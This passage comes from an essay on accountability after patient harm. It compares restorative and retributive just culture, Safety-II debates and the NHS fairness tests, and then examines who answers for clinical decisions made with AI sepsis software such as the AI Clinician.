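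Dekker turns to restorative justice for that. It aims to repair the damage an act has done to people and their relationships, whereas retributive justice imposes a punishment in proportion to the wrong. *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter of Dekker's book *Just Culture*, sets out the questions people ask under each approach.

| Retributive questions | Restorative questions |
|---|---|
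| Which rule did someone break? | Who has suffered harm, or could have? |
| Who broke it? | What do they need? |
| How serious was it, and what does the person deserve? | Who has an obligation to meet those needs? |
| Who has the authority to decide? | How can the wider community help to learn from the event? |

Retributive and restorative approaches treat accountability differently. Dekker describes an account in the retributive sense as something that people have to pay or settle. But an account is also a description of what happened. In a restorative process, the people involved describe what they did and why, hear how it affected others, and agree what each of them will do to put things right. Dekker calls this "forward-looking accountability" (quoted in de Boer and Kaptein).

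Staff may also need help after an incident. After the missed drug, the patient might need further treatment and an honest explanation, while the nurse might need support and a way back to work. The hospital would be obliged to make clear who gives the drug in future. A checklist by Dekker (2024) covers these needs and obligations in four goals: involving everyone in considering the right thing to do, helping people heal emotionally, returning the practitioner to work, and addressing the systemic causes.

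Patients may also care about how the hospital handles the process after harm. *Humanising processes after harm part 2* describes *substantive* needs, which concern the harm itself, *procedural* needs, which concern how people communicate and make decisions about it, and *psychological* needs for acknowledgement and respect. For example, a hospital could fail a family by refusing to meet with them, even if it pays fair compensation.

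A restorative approach also changes how hospitals apologize. Hospitals often give an informal explanation and promise an investigation. According to *Humanizing harm*, studies have found that this does not reduce formal complaints and can be associated with a higher risk of litigation. In a restorative approach, hospitals find out what happened and what the people affected need, and then offer an apology that includes action to repair the harm and prevent more. New Zealand used a restorative process to respond to people injured by surgical mesh, and mental health services in Australia and England have piloted the approach.

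Retributive justice is easier to defend than this contrast may suggest. *Improving responses to safety incidents* distinguishes it from revenge because its penalties are proportionate, free of personal emotion and given only to people who have done wrong. A hospital that applied the principle properly would not punish the nurse. Dekker questions who decides what counts as wrongdoing and whether that process is fair.

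The restorative questions can bring conflicting needs into the open, but someone still has to decide between them. For example, a bereaved family may need to know that a particular surgeon will never operate again, while the surgeon needs a way back to work.

### Leveson's criticisms

Leveson published a long critique of Safety-II in 2020 and has since developed it in a paper on healthcare. She argues that Hollnagel has misdescribed the field, since purely reactive safety work has never been the norm and hospitals didn't wait for outbreaks before introducing infection control. Haavik notes that Hollnagel invented the label "Safety-I" and that hardly anyone outside his camp uses it.

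Hollnagel and colleagues even count Leveson's accident model, STAMP, as an example of Safety-I because, they say, it works back from an outcome to its causes. That is hard to reconcile with her use of feedback loops and her denial that root causes exist. Lawton (2018) makes a related point in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, replying to Mannion and Braithwaite that hospitals should not dismiss Safety-I just because they have often practised it in ways that neglect systems thinking.

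Three of Leveson's criticisms bear more directly on what a hospital should do.

**The terms are vague.** Many things can "go right" in a hospital without making anyone safer. Patients may enjoy their meals, or managers may raise profits by cutting staff, which could well make care more dangerous. Leveson prefers to define safety as freedom from losses that stakeholders find unacceptable, and to work on the hazards that lead to those losses.

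Hollnagel and colleagues offer a narrower definition than she allows, since they want everyday clinical work to achieve its stated purposes. However, Haavik records a further objection from critics, that Safety-II turns back into Safety-I once someone defines success precisely. If success means that no patient comes to harm, the two definitions are nearly the same. Defenders can reasonably answer that Safety-II is valuable for where it directs researchers' attention. Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues, in *Resilience Engineering concepts, Safety-II language, FRAM practice, and co-creating communities*, regard Hollnagel's contribution as a new way of seeing patient safety rather than a fixed doctrine. Even so, a hospital needs a definite standard to judge whether a change has worked.

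**People learn little about risk from work that goes well.** When a risky shortcut causes no harm, staff conclude that it is safe. Clinicians used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw caused it to give a patient a massive overdose. Leveson also draws on Rasmussen to argue that people usually find the boundary of safe work only by crossing it, and often don't find it even then.

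She is right that a good outcome proves very little. But the Safety-II proposal is to study how staff got through the shift, which can reveal a risky shortcut before it harms anyone. Her own case supports this. The missed drug caused a problem three times before investigators using her methods found out why. Someone watching routine handovers could have noticed much earlier that they never covered the drug. The observer would also have needed to know that a new operation was coming and required the drug, which is the kind of thing people use a hazard analysis to find out. In this case the two methods would have worked best together.

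**Front-line staff cannot make a system resilient.** Leveson objects to the suggestion, which she finds in some Safety-II writing, that nurses and doctors should be responsible for anticipating adverse events. People can adapt only if the system's design lets them tell that something is wrong, gives them accurate information in time to act on it, and provides some means of intervening. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, highly trained operators could not prevent disaster because the tsunami had flooded the electrical equipment in the basement. For the same reason, a hospital installs backup generators rather than relying on its staff to cope without power.

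Hollnagel and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They want organisations to give staff time to reflect, share experience and learn, and they describe the safety manager's job as making everyday work easier. But they do not specify who has to provide the time. Hollnagel told PSNet, a US government patient safety website, that clinicians face so many kinds of pressure that they have no time to really reflect. An approach that depends on their reflection therefore needs a manager with the power to free up their time, and Leveson's approach is better for identifying that manager.

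### Assigned duties and accounts of the work

For Leveson, accountability starts with duties assigned before any harm occurs. If a patient is harmed, investigators can ask whether the assigned controls were adequate and whether the people responsible were able to carry them out. Each level of the organisation answers mainly to the level above.

Hollnagel and Dekker rely more on the people who do the work. If clinicians keep patients safe largely through adjustments that no job description mentions, a list of duties will leave out much of what keeps patients safe. Staff have to explain how they really work, and managers have to make it safe for them to do so. In Dekker's version, staff also explain this to the patient and the family, who have a say in what should happen next.

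Both arrangements can fail. A list of duties may describe work as imagined. For example, a policy could make the senior nurse responsible for checking every drug before surgery, although on most days one senior nurse covers two wards. Accounts from staff can fall short because the staff may lack the authority to fix the problems they describe. The nurse in Leveson's case could explain everything honestly to the patient, but she could not redesign the handover or the electronic record. When people in a restorative meeting ask whose obligation that redesign is, someone with the authority to carry it out needs to answer.

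For this reason a hospital could sensibly use both. It could assign each serious hazard an owner, who must regularly find out how staff actually do the work. After an accident, the owner could take part in the restorative meeting and answer for the parts of the system that front-line staff do not control.

The harder disagreement is over how far managers should restrict what staff do. Hollnagel and colleagues write that safety "cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work", which is too strong as a general rule. A spinal connector that does not fit an intravenous syringe is a constraint on normal work, and it prevents a mistake that decades of warnings failed to prevent. Leveson thinks people usually vary their work for good reasons and wants constraints only at the boundary of safe behaviour.

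People can define more of these boundaries in advance when the work is predictable. Hollnagel and colleagues regard aviation as well understood and much of healthcare as too complex to specify, but Leveson describes air transport as extremely complex and constantly changing too. Predictability probably varies by task. A hospital can specify in detail how to give a spinal injection and hold named people to that specification. In a crowded emergency department, many important decisions concern combinations of patients, staff and beds that nobody foresaw, and managers often learn how staff handled them only if the staff are willing to tell them.

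## Just culture: judging individual conduct within a faulty system

Staff are more likely to explain how they really work if they trust managers not to punish them for it. Hospitals cannot rule out punishment entirely, because a few people do harm by ignoring dangers they know about. A *just culture* is a policy of not punishing honest error while sanctioning reckless or malicious conduct. Its supporters accept that most harm has causes throughout the system, but they think a hospital must sometimes decide whether one person behaved wrongly. Several have written questions to help managers decide consistently, and to judge what a person did rather than how badly the patient was hurt.

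### Reason's tests and Marx's classes

James Reason, who devised the Swiss cheese model, also drew up a decision tree for judging unsafe acts. An investigator first asks whether the person intended both the action and the harm. If so, it is sabotage. If not, the investigator asks whether the person was ill or had taken drugs or alcohol, and whether they knowingly broke a safety procedure. Knowingly breaking a procedure may be reckless, but only if the procedure was available, correct and possible to follow. Otherwise, most of the fault lies with the organisation.

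The next step is the *substitution test*, in which the investigator imagines a colleague with similar training and experience in the same situation, knowing only what the person knew at the time. If the colleague would probably have done the same thing, there is little point in blaming the person, because a replacement would make the same mistake. If the colleague would have acted differently, the investigator looks for gaps in training or experience before considering negligence. Reason also asks about any history of unsafe acts, since someone who repeatedly makes blameless mistakes may still need training or counselling.

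David Marx, an American safety consultant, proposed a simpler scheme in 2001 with three classes of conduct. *Just Culture for Medical Students* (Shah, Portnoy and colleagues, 2021) describes teaching students to match each class with a response.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | An unintended slip or mistake | A nurse picks up the wrong one of two similar vials | Console |
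| At-risk behaviour | Skipping a safeguard because the risk seems small or everyone skips it | A nurse stops scanning wristbands because the scanner is slow | Coach |
| Reckless behaviour | Consciously ignoring a serious and unjustifiable risk | A surgeon operates after drinking | Punish |

Under Marx's scheme, a manager's response does not depend on the outcome. The manager would punish the surgeon even if the operation went well, and console the nurse who picked up the wrong vial even if the patient died.

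### The NHS questions

The NHS has based its guidance on Reason's work. Its National Patient Safety Agency produced an "incident decision tree", and NHS England's *A just culture guide* replaced it in 2018. The guide was for managers who already suspected that a member of staff needed support or supervision to work safely. It kept decisions about blame out of safety investigations, so that staff would speak more freely to investigators.

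In May 2025 NHS England's *Being fair tool* replaced the guide. Managers may use it only if a systems-based review of the incident has begun and has raised concerns about someone's conduct or fitness to practise. A member of the patient safety team and a member of the workforce team must use it together. They first consider Dekker's restorative questions about harm, needs and obligations, then work through five tests.

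1. **Substitution.** Would staff in the same peer group, with comparable experience and qualifications, have acted the same way? If the answer is no or unclear, the managers check whether the person received the same training as their peers, whether supervision was adequate, and whether they have allowed for differences in background, such as training in another country.
2. **Foresight.** Did an agreed protocol or accepted practice cover the action? Was it workable, and did it reflect what staff actually do?
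3. **Deliberate harm.** Is there any suggestion of recklessness, wilful neglect or an intention to cause harm? If so, the managers may contact the professional regulator or the police.
4. **Health.** Is there any sign of drug or alcohol use, or of physical or mental illness that may have affected the person's actions?
5. **Mitigating circumstances.** Does anything else significantly excuse what the person did? If not, the managers can consider extra training, supervision or disciplinary action.

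If peers would have done the same, or if no workable protocol applied, the managers normally stop there and return to the systems review. They therefore have to rule out the common explanations for a mistake before they consider fault. The one exception is that they may continue if they are still concerned that the person was reckless, wilfully neglectful or malicious. A manager who begins with a strong suspicion can therefore carry on even when the tests suggest the person was not at fault.

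### The nurse and the missing drug

Leveson's case of the missing drug shows the uses and limits of these tests. Nobody had told the nurse that a new operation required the drug. The case comes from *A Systems Approach to Analyzing and Preventing Hospital Adverse Events*, in which Samost, Dekker and colleagues (2016) used CAST to analyse 30 adverse events in cardiovascular surgery at a large medical centre. They traced individuals' unsafe actions to the design of the system, not to negligence or incompetence.

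| Test | Conclusion about the nurse | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | A colleague would very likely have left out the drug too, so she is not at fault | Why the hospital started a new operation without telling its nurses what it required |
| Foresight | No protocol told her to give the drug or to check that someone else had | Who should have written one |
| Deliberate harm, health and mitigation | Nothing suggests recklessness or illness, and her ignorance was not her doing | Why the surgeon and the record system did not correct it |
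| Marx's classes | The closest fit is human error, so her manager consoles her | Why routine work that had always been safe became dangerous |

All the tests lead to the sensible conclusion that the hospital should not punish her. But Marx's category fits awkwardly, because the nurse did not slip or forget anything. She prepared the patient exactly as she had prepared similar patients before. A strict manager might even call her conduct at-risk, arguing that a careful nurse would ask what an unfamiliar operation required. Marx's definitions do not settle whether that is fair, because it depends on whether nurses at the hospital were expected to ask.

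The tests also lead to no conclusion about anyone else. If the managers repeated them for the surgeon, the surgeon might pass, because Leveson reports that the doctor was also confused about who should give the drug, and another surgeon at the same hospital might have made the same assumption. The person who approved the new operation might pass too, if no one there usually reviewed handovers when introducing a procedure. Everyone could be cleared, even though the same omission happened three times before anyone investigated it with Leveson's methods. If the same nurse had been on duty each time, managers using Reason's question about past unsafe acts might have sent her for retraining in a duty she had never been assigned.

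### Wachter and Pronovost on repeated breaches

Unlike the nurse, who did not know about the requirement she failed to meet, some staff know a safety rule and repeatedly break it. In 2009 Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two doctors prominent in American patient safety, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that "no blame" was the wrong response for such staff. Wachter still thought "no blame" was right for innocent slips, which he told MDedge make up most errors (*More accountability needed to improve patient safety*).

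Their main example was hand hygiene. In *Physician Accountability for Violation of Safety Rules* (2009), on The Health Care Blog, Wachter wrote that staff at most hospitals cleaned their hands between 30% and 70% of the times they should have, despite gel dispensers every couple of feet and posters of leaders doing it properly. He added that his own hospital would suspend him for failing to sign his discharge notes, but that he could have skipped hand hygiene for five years without any consequence. The two doctors relied on an estimate, given in Infection Control Today's *Preventing Medical Errors*, that infections caught during treatment kill about 100,000 people a year in the United States.

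*Medical Error and Individual Accountability* (Neerukonda, 2011) describes a proposal to penalise staff for breaking a rule only under certain conditions. Experts must have approved the rule as reasonable, the hospital must have tried education and counselling, and the person must have broken the rule more than once. Under the proposal, a doctor might then lose the right to practise at the hospital for a week or two, and nurses and technicians should face consistent consequences for the same conduct.

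Wachter and Pronovost also defended the principle behind the penalties. They described "no blame" as a tool for making care safer rather than a moral requirement, and said hospitals should stop using it when it does not work. They warned that if the professions would not discipline their own members, legislators and regulators would do it instead, and more clumsily.

The hand-hygiene figures are good evidence that dispensers and posters were not enough, but weaker evidence for penalties. The two doctors had not found a single hospital that enforced meaningful penalties, so they had no results to show whether punishment makes care safer. Wachter also wrote that staff "choose not to (or forget to)" clean their hands, but only choosing not to is a knowing breach. Someone who cleans their hands dozens of times a shift will sometimes forget, and an observer cannot easily tell whether a lapse was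 deliberate. Limiting penalties to repeated breaches reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Their proposal is also hard to combine with the tests. If only half the staff on a ward clean their hands, someone who fails to do so passes the substitution test, because a typical colleague might well have done the same. The NHS foresight test does not help, because a rule that half the staff ignore hardly reflects accepted practice. Both tests therefore tend to excuse a bad habit once it is common enough. To avoid that, a hospital would have to compare the person with a conscientious colleague instead of a typical one, and decide what a conscientious colleague would do.

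Neerukonda contrasts the proposal with the surgeon Atul Gawande's view that clinicians should work like pit crews, with the whole team accountable for the result. Team members would then have a reason to remind each other about hand hygiene. But the team may not be able to correct a senior surgeon who ignores the reminders, the kind of person Wachter mostly had in mind.

### The problem of many hands

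In 1980 the political philosopher Dennis Thompson described what he called the *problem of many hands*. So many public officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson proposed that an individual can still be morally responsible if what they did or failed to do contributed to the outcome and they met the traditional conditions of control and knowledge.

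These criteria are more useful than the substitution test in the missing-drug case. The nurse contributed to the harm, but she did not know, and had no reason to suspect, that anything had changed. Whoever introduced the operation may also have acted in ignorance, perhaps assuming the surgeon would give the drug. But finding out was arguably part of introducing a new operation safely, so their ignorance is harder to excuse.

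Mary Dixon-Woods, who studies healthcare improvement, and Pronovost later applied the idea to entire health systems. They argued that hospitals, suppliers, regulators and professional bodies all affect safety, but that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the overall result. Hospitals can even make things worse by each solving the same problem separately. If every hospital designs its own drug labels, for example, doctors have to learn a new set whenever they change hospitals. Dixon-Woods and Pronovost wanted the whole sector to coordinate such decisions. Pronovost's two arguments are compatible, since holding doctors responsible for failing to clean their hands doesn't require blaming them for confusing labels.

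### What staff in five hospitals said

The most detailed evidence on how staff think about individual duty comes from Aveling, Parker and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *What is the role of individual accountability in patient safety?* They studied two hospitals in low-income African countries and three in England. They spent 664 hours over 132 days watching clinical work and meetings, and interviewed 126 people, from nurses and technicians to senior managers. The hospitals appear under invented names.

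Aveling and her colleagues argue that it is fair to hold someone accountable only if they know the standard, are responsible for meeting it, and have the freedom and resources to do so. Staff often lacked one or more of these. Many clinical areas in the African hospitals had no protocols for matters such as prescribing antibiotics. The English hospitals had so many policies, and changed them so often, that staff said they could not keep up. Shortages were much worse in Africa, but at one English hospital the researchers watched a team about to put a breathing tube into a child when the only laryngoscope they had was not a child's size.

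Some staff responded by doing more than their jobs required. When African neonatal staff ran out of machines to help babies breathe, they built their own devices. Nurses in an English neonatal unit did hourly observations for colleagues who were too busy. Without this effort, more patients would probably have come to harm.

Others did less than they could have. In an English hospital, a frail patient who had partly fallen out of bed hung there in distress for several minutes while staff who knew about it finished cleaning another bed. In an African hospital, a very sick baby waited hours for fluids and antibiotics. A junior doctor first blamed the parents for not bringing the drugs and later claimed the hospital had run out, but a senior doctor found them nearby within minutes. The shortages were real, but they had also become an excuse, and the junior doctor had picked up the general belief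 that nothing was ever available.

In the clearest case of individual failing, twin babies died after a doctor missed a Sunday ward round without good reason and nobody acted on their worsening infection. At the meeting to review the deaths, the senior doctor told the staff, "The system may have problems, but you must do your part."

Many people thought it unfair to hold individuals to account at all. Managers in both settings pointed to budgets, targets and staffing levels that higher authorities had imposed. "I don't think anybody has the right to penalise us," one senior manager in Africa said. A nurse at the other African hospital asked what staff could do if the director did not limit admissions once capacity had run out.

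Staff also distrusted the procedures for judging them. African trainees feared humiliation and corrupt prosecutions, and what they wrote in patients' notes did not always match what had happened. English staff had more faith in legal procedures, but some kept quiet about safety concerns for fear of bullying or damage to their careers. A well-designed set of questions will not help much in these conditions, because the managers who use it may never receive an honest account.

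Aveling and colleagues conclude that hospitals should stop treating blame as a choice between "the system" and "the individual". Staff work under norms they did not choose, but they also sustain or change those norms. Hospitals need to be able to punish culpable failures, provided that the process is predictable and fair and the penalty is proportionate.

The study is better evidence for this picture of how norms and individuals affect each other than for comparisons between countries, because the researchers observed two of the three English hospitals for only six and nine days. Observation also cannot prove a moral conclusion. The researchers saw what the absent doctor's colleagues thought of him, and they agreed that he deserved blame. In most of the cases they describe, the person had limited choice, and reasonable people could disagree about how much blame to assign.

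### How consistently people classify the same act

A just culture is fair only if similar conduct gets a similar response. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026) tested how people in Spain apply Marx's three classes, with human error renamed "honest error". They made seven short comic-style videos based on real incidents in hospitals, primary care and nursing homes. The 449 participants were 318 healthcare professionals and managers and 131 representatives of the public, such as journalists and members of patient associations. In each session, participants watched two videos, classified the acts in them individually and gave written reasons before any discussion.

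The researchers had already agreed on a classification for every act, after testing the videos on 60 other professionals. Of the participants' 2,610 usable answers, 48.4% matched the researchers' classifications. If participants had assigned the same labels at random, about 37% would have matched.

| Researchers' classification | Participants chose honest error | Participants chose at-risk | Participants chose reckless |
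|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | 48.3% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| At-risk behaviour | 24.2% | 46.0% | 29.8% |
| Reckless behaviour | 9.0% | 23.6% | 67.4% |

Under Marx's scheme, these differences would change what happens to people. When the researchers classed behaviour as at-risk, for which the response is coaching, almost three in ten of the participants' answers put it in the class for which the response is punishment. Agreement was highest on reckless acts, though these accounted for only 178 answers.

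Participants' reasons were more consistent than their labels. They tended to excuse a mistake made under pressure but not the failure to use an available check. In one nursing-home video, 56% called it an honest error when an assistant prepared the wrong medication, and 73% called it at-risk behaviour when someone then gave that medication to the wrong resident. By this reasoning, most people would probably excuse the nurse in Leveson's case, because the hospital had no check she could have used.

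Some acts did not fit the scheme. For three acts in a video about a primary care consultation, including prescribing again without reading the patient's history, around half of the primary care professionals gave no usable answer. Across the study, most unusable answers were blank, but some people chose more than one class or wrote that no safety incident had occurred.

The study probably makes the classes look less reliable than they would be in practice. The researchers deliberately chose acts close to the boundaries between classes, and they excluded anyone who had served on a formal patient safety or just culture committee. Two trained managers working through the NHS questions together might agree more often. The low match with the researchers' answers could also mean that participants agreed with each other on a different answer. But they clearly disagreed on some acts, and Lorenzo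 and colleagues found the most mixed judgements in the primary care and trauma videos.

### Who draws the line

Dekker objects to just culture tools mainly because they treat blameworthiness as a property of the act, which a manager can detect by asking the right questions. In his view, people decide which acts are blameworthy, so it matters who those people are and what they stand to gain. The NHS tool leaves the decision to two hospital employees, whose employer may benefit if they attribute a problem to one nurse rather than to its staffing. The tool does not require them to include a patient or anyone independent.

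Research on surgical training supports Dekker's point. The sociologist Charles Bosk, whose work Aveling and colleagues discuss, found that nearly all surgeons agreed that some failings were unforgivable. But they also disciplined trainees for departing from a senior surgeon's personal preferences, which another senior surgeon might not have shared. Dekker's objection is strongest when the judgment depends on such preferences. It is weaker for a doctor who misses a ward round without reason, which almost everyone would consider unacceptable. The Spanish results show the same pattern, with the most agreement about reckless conduct.

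In *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care*, McCarthy (2025) notes that hindsight bias also changes how people judge an act, depending on how serious its result was. Under just culture, the result is not supposed to affect the judgement. The nurse had left out the same drug before earlier operations and nobody objected, because those patients did not need it. Lorenzo and colleagues left deaths out of their videos to limit this bias, so their figures do not show how people would classify the same acts after a death, when a hospital is under the most pressure to blame someone.

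Hospitals may also judge some groups of staff more harshly than others. Wachter complained that they were especially lenient towards doctors. One reason, according to Neerukonda, is that many American doctors are not hospital employees, so a hospital that disciplines them risks losing them and their patients. Aveling and colleagues found that managers in all five hospitals they studied often felt unable to discipline senior doctors. At one African site, nurses could not challenge doctors who failed to use the surgical safety checklist, and the hospital eventually abandoned the checklist.

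NHS England wrote its 2018 guide partly to reduce unconscious bias, and compared this aim with efforts by NHS trusts to reduce disproportionate disciplinary action against black and minority ethnic staff. The newer tool prompts managers to consider cultural differences and training abroad. *Promote a culture of openness and learning*, from the UK's nursing regulator, the NMC, adds any history of bullying, harassment or discrimination in the team. These prompts should help a fair-minded manager notice what they have overlooked. They could do less about bias in a manager's choice of whose conduct to question, since the tool applies only after someone has raised a concern.

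Researchers could measure this bias by giving trained reviewers case files that differ only in the staff member's profession, the staff member's apparent ethnicity and the patient's outcome. Hospitals could also compare the staff they refer for review with the staff involved in similar incidents.

Seniority may matter even more. Managers usually apply these tests to clinicians and treat managers' decisions as part of "the system". Aveling and colleagues object because managers also make choices, and some can set standards for everyone else. In the missing-drug case, even-handed reviewers would ask the same questions of whoever approved the new operation: what they knew, what a competent colleague in that post would have checked, and whether they had the time and authority to check it.

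## Who answers for a clinical decision made with AI

After a nurse fails to give a drug, managers can ask everyone involved what they knew and why they acted as they did. This is harder when a doctor has followed advice from software that learned from thousands of old patient records, because even the software's developers may be unable to explain the advice. Doctors, philosophers and engineers disagree about who should answer for the result, although most agree that the software cannot. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is because an AI system cannot choose to do anything else, and so does not act voluntarily.

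### The clinician who makes the final decision

The simplest answer is that the clinician who makes the final decision is responsible for it. NHS England's guidance follows this approach. It requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision and warns that the law may hold that person accountable, according to *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024).

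There are good reasons for this view. The clinician can examine the patient, ask what they want and refuse the software's advice. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) describes an implicit promise by clinicians and hospitals to use good judgement, act competently and heal, and patients rely on that promise. Patients also tend to believe that their doctor wishes them well, but software has no goodwill. Clinicians who know they will answer for a decision are less likely to become complacent. If "the computer advised it" were a full excuse, patients could no longer count on anyone to take responsibility for their care.

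Doctors already rely on equipment they cannot fully explain. For example, many heart-tracing (ECG) machines print an automatic interpretation, and the doctor remains responsible for deciding what to do about it.

These are strong reasons to think the clinician owes the patient an explanation. They are weaker reasons to blame the clinician whenever the advice is wrong, because the clinician chose to follow it but did not produce it.

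### The AI Clinician and the waterlogged patient

Habli and colleagues accept that clinicians control and understand their own final choice, but call this "only half of the picture". They argue that AI weakens both traditional conditions for moral responsibility. Clinicians have less control because they cannot change how the software reaches its advice or be sure that it reflects their aims, and less knowledge because they often cannot find out why it gave that advice.

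Their example is the AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London developed for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give intravenous fluid to raise the patient's blood pressure and, if that is not enough, add vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. More than 40% of patients who reach this stage, known as septic shock, die in hospital. Specialists still disagree about how to balance the two treatments, so reliable advice for each patient would be valuable.

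*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes the AI Clinician, which uses reinforcement learning, a technique in which software learns which actions tend to lead to a good result later. The developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients with sepsis in Boston. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 clinical states. For a new patient, the software finds the closest state and recommends the doses it estimates are most likely to prevent death.

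This method has predictable weaknesses. The software considers the patient's current state but not how they reached it, so it could recommend a sudden change in dose that most doctors would avoid. It could also act on a strange blood result that a doctor would dismiss as a laboratory error. Most important for responsibility, the electronic record omits parts of a patient's fluid balance, such as water lost through the skin and breath, so the software could recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged.

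### Who could have known, and who could have prevented it

Suppose a doctor follows that advice and the extra fluid harms the patient. Habli and colleagues consider whether the clinicians, the developers and the safety engineers should answer for the harm. The hospital's managers should be considered too, because they decide whether to use the software and how many patients each doctor looks after.

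| Actor | What they could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor at the bedside | That the patient was already overloaded with fluid, but probably not why the software recommended more | Refuse the advice |
| Developers | That the records leave out things a doctor can see, but nothing about this patient | Add the missing information, limit the doses or warn users |
| Safety engineers | That fluid for an overloaded patient is a hazard, but not every situation that could lead to it | Require a safeguard, or advise against using the software |
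| Hospital managers | How busy the doctors were, and whether anyone had tested the software locally | Allow time for checks, delay the launch or switch the software off |

Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody "robustly" meets both conditions. But the doctor in this version of the case comes close to meeting them, because the overload is easy to see and the advice is easy to refuse. Their conclusion is more convincing if the doctor is covering a full unit at night and the signs are subtle.

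The argument is more convincing if clinicians cannot see the error from the bedside. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) tested a later model, also trained on Boston intensive care records. They raised the lactate values given to the model, a sign that the circulation is failing, and left the other measurements unchanged. Guidelines call for more treatment as lactate rises, but the model recommended about 15% less at moderate to high levels than at the lowest level.

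Ren and Liao think the model had copied what doctors do for dying patients. Very high lactate is common near death, when doctors often keep the patient comfortable by withdrawing drugs. The records did not identify these cases. The model still scored better on standard tests than another model that responded correctly to lactate.

A doctor who saw one low dose on a screen could not have discovered this. The developers could have, but only with a test that was not standard in their field. In such a case the doctor can refuse the advice, but only the developers can learn what is wrong with it. This supports Habli and colleagues' main recommendation, to include developers and safety engineers when judging who is morally accountable for harm.

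They also want society to update its idea of moral responsibility, and to agree on how much loss of control and uncertainty is acceptable before a hospital uses such a system. But they do not say what the new idea should be, or how to divide responsibility among the people on the longer list.

### What has become of the AI Clinician

The fluid example is still hypothetical because, as far as the published record shows, no doctor has yet treated a patient on the software's advice. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reports that the developers planned to test the software in UK hospitals and commercialise it.

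Most of the work since then has concerned safety. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) examined how the software handled four clinical hazards. The researchers also retrained it with a penalty for breaking safety rules written by intensive care experts. This made it safer in the situations they considered, according to the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician*.

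The next step was to run the software in "shadow mode", using real patients' data without showing the results to the doctors treating them. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* records that an ethics committee approved this study in January 2022. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of a trial register entry, off-duty intensive care doctors reviewed the software's output. The same entry describes a bedside study in four intensive care units to test whether the system was practical before a large randomised trial. The bedside study was due to run from February to June 2023, but the entry still lists it as not yet recruiting, and another copy, also titled *AI Clinician XP2*, shows no update since February 2023. Imperial does not appear to have published results from either study.

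Similar projects have also been slow to reach patients. Ren and Liao write that clinical use of this kind of AI "remains far from reality". *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a recent review, notes that most of the evidence still comes from past records. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* that such evidence is limited because software that looks for the best outcome tends to favour treatments that doctors rarely gave to similar patients. The records therefore cannot show whether those treatments work. The data may also be missing when doctors need them. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) describes an assessment of the AI Clinician for emergency departments, in which fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour.

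Matthieu Komorowski, one of the AI Clinician's developers, has since questioned some assumptions behind AI for sepsis. In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) argue that current models cannot distinguish sepsis that doctors can reverse from sepsis that is part of dying. If AI has any role in end-of-life decisions, they want it to remain subordinate to human judgement. The AI Clinician learned to prevent deaths, which is the wrong goal for a patient who would rather be comfortable. The need to find out what the patient wants is perhaps the best argument for keeping a clinician responsible for the decision.

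### Checking everything or trusting blindly

Habli and colleagues argue that calling the software advisory and leaving the decision to the clinician does not solve the problem. If clinicians work out the best treatment themselves, the software adds little, and if they accept its advice blindly, they have even less control and knowledge. Lawton and colleagues add that a clinician who decides first and then consults the software avoids the problem only when its advice matches the decision.

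The choice may be less stark. A doctor could check only for information the software lacks, which in the fluid example means looking at the patient for signs of overload. Experiments suggest that doctors can catch some bad advice. In a simulated intensive care unit with no time pressure, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*).

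For such selective checks to work, doctors need to know where the software is weak. Whether that knowledge is enough to make them responsible depends on what the knowledge condition requires. If doctors must understand exactly how the software produced a recommendation, almost none could meet the condition, and few would be responsible for how they use an automatic ECG reading either. If they only need to know when the advice is reliable, developers and hospitals can help them meet it by testing the software and telling them what it misses. Doctors would then have much less of an excuse for ignoring a clear warning, and developers would bear more responsibility if they never gave one.

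### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if the operator had little control. She calls this a *moral crumple zone*, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

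Ryan, Porter and colleagues analyse a case from outside medicine in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software kept reclassifying the pedestrian, and each time it lost track of the person's path. The safety driver was distracted and reacted too late. Investigators also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its failure to monitor the driver's attention, and weak regulation. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable. The case shows that a person who is partly at fault, as the driver was, can still receive more than their share of the blame.

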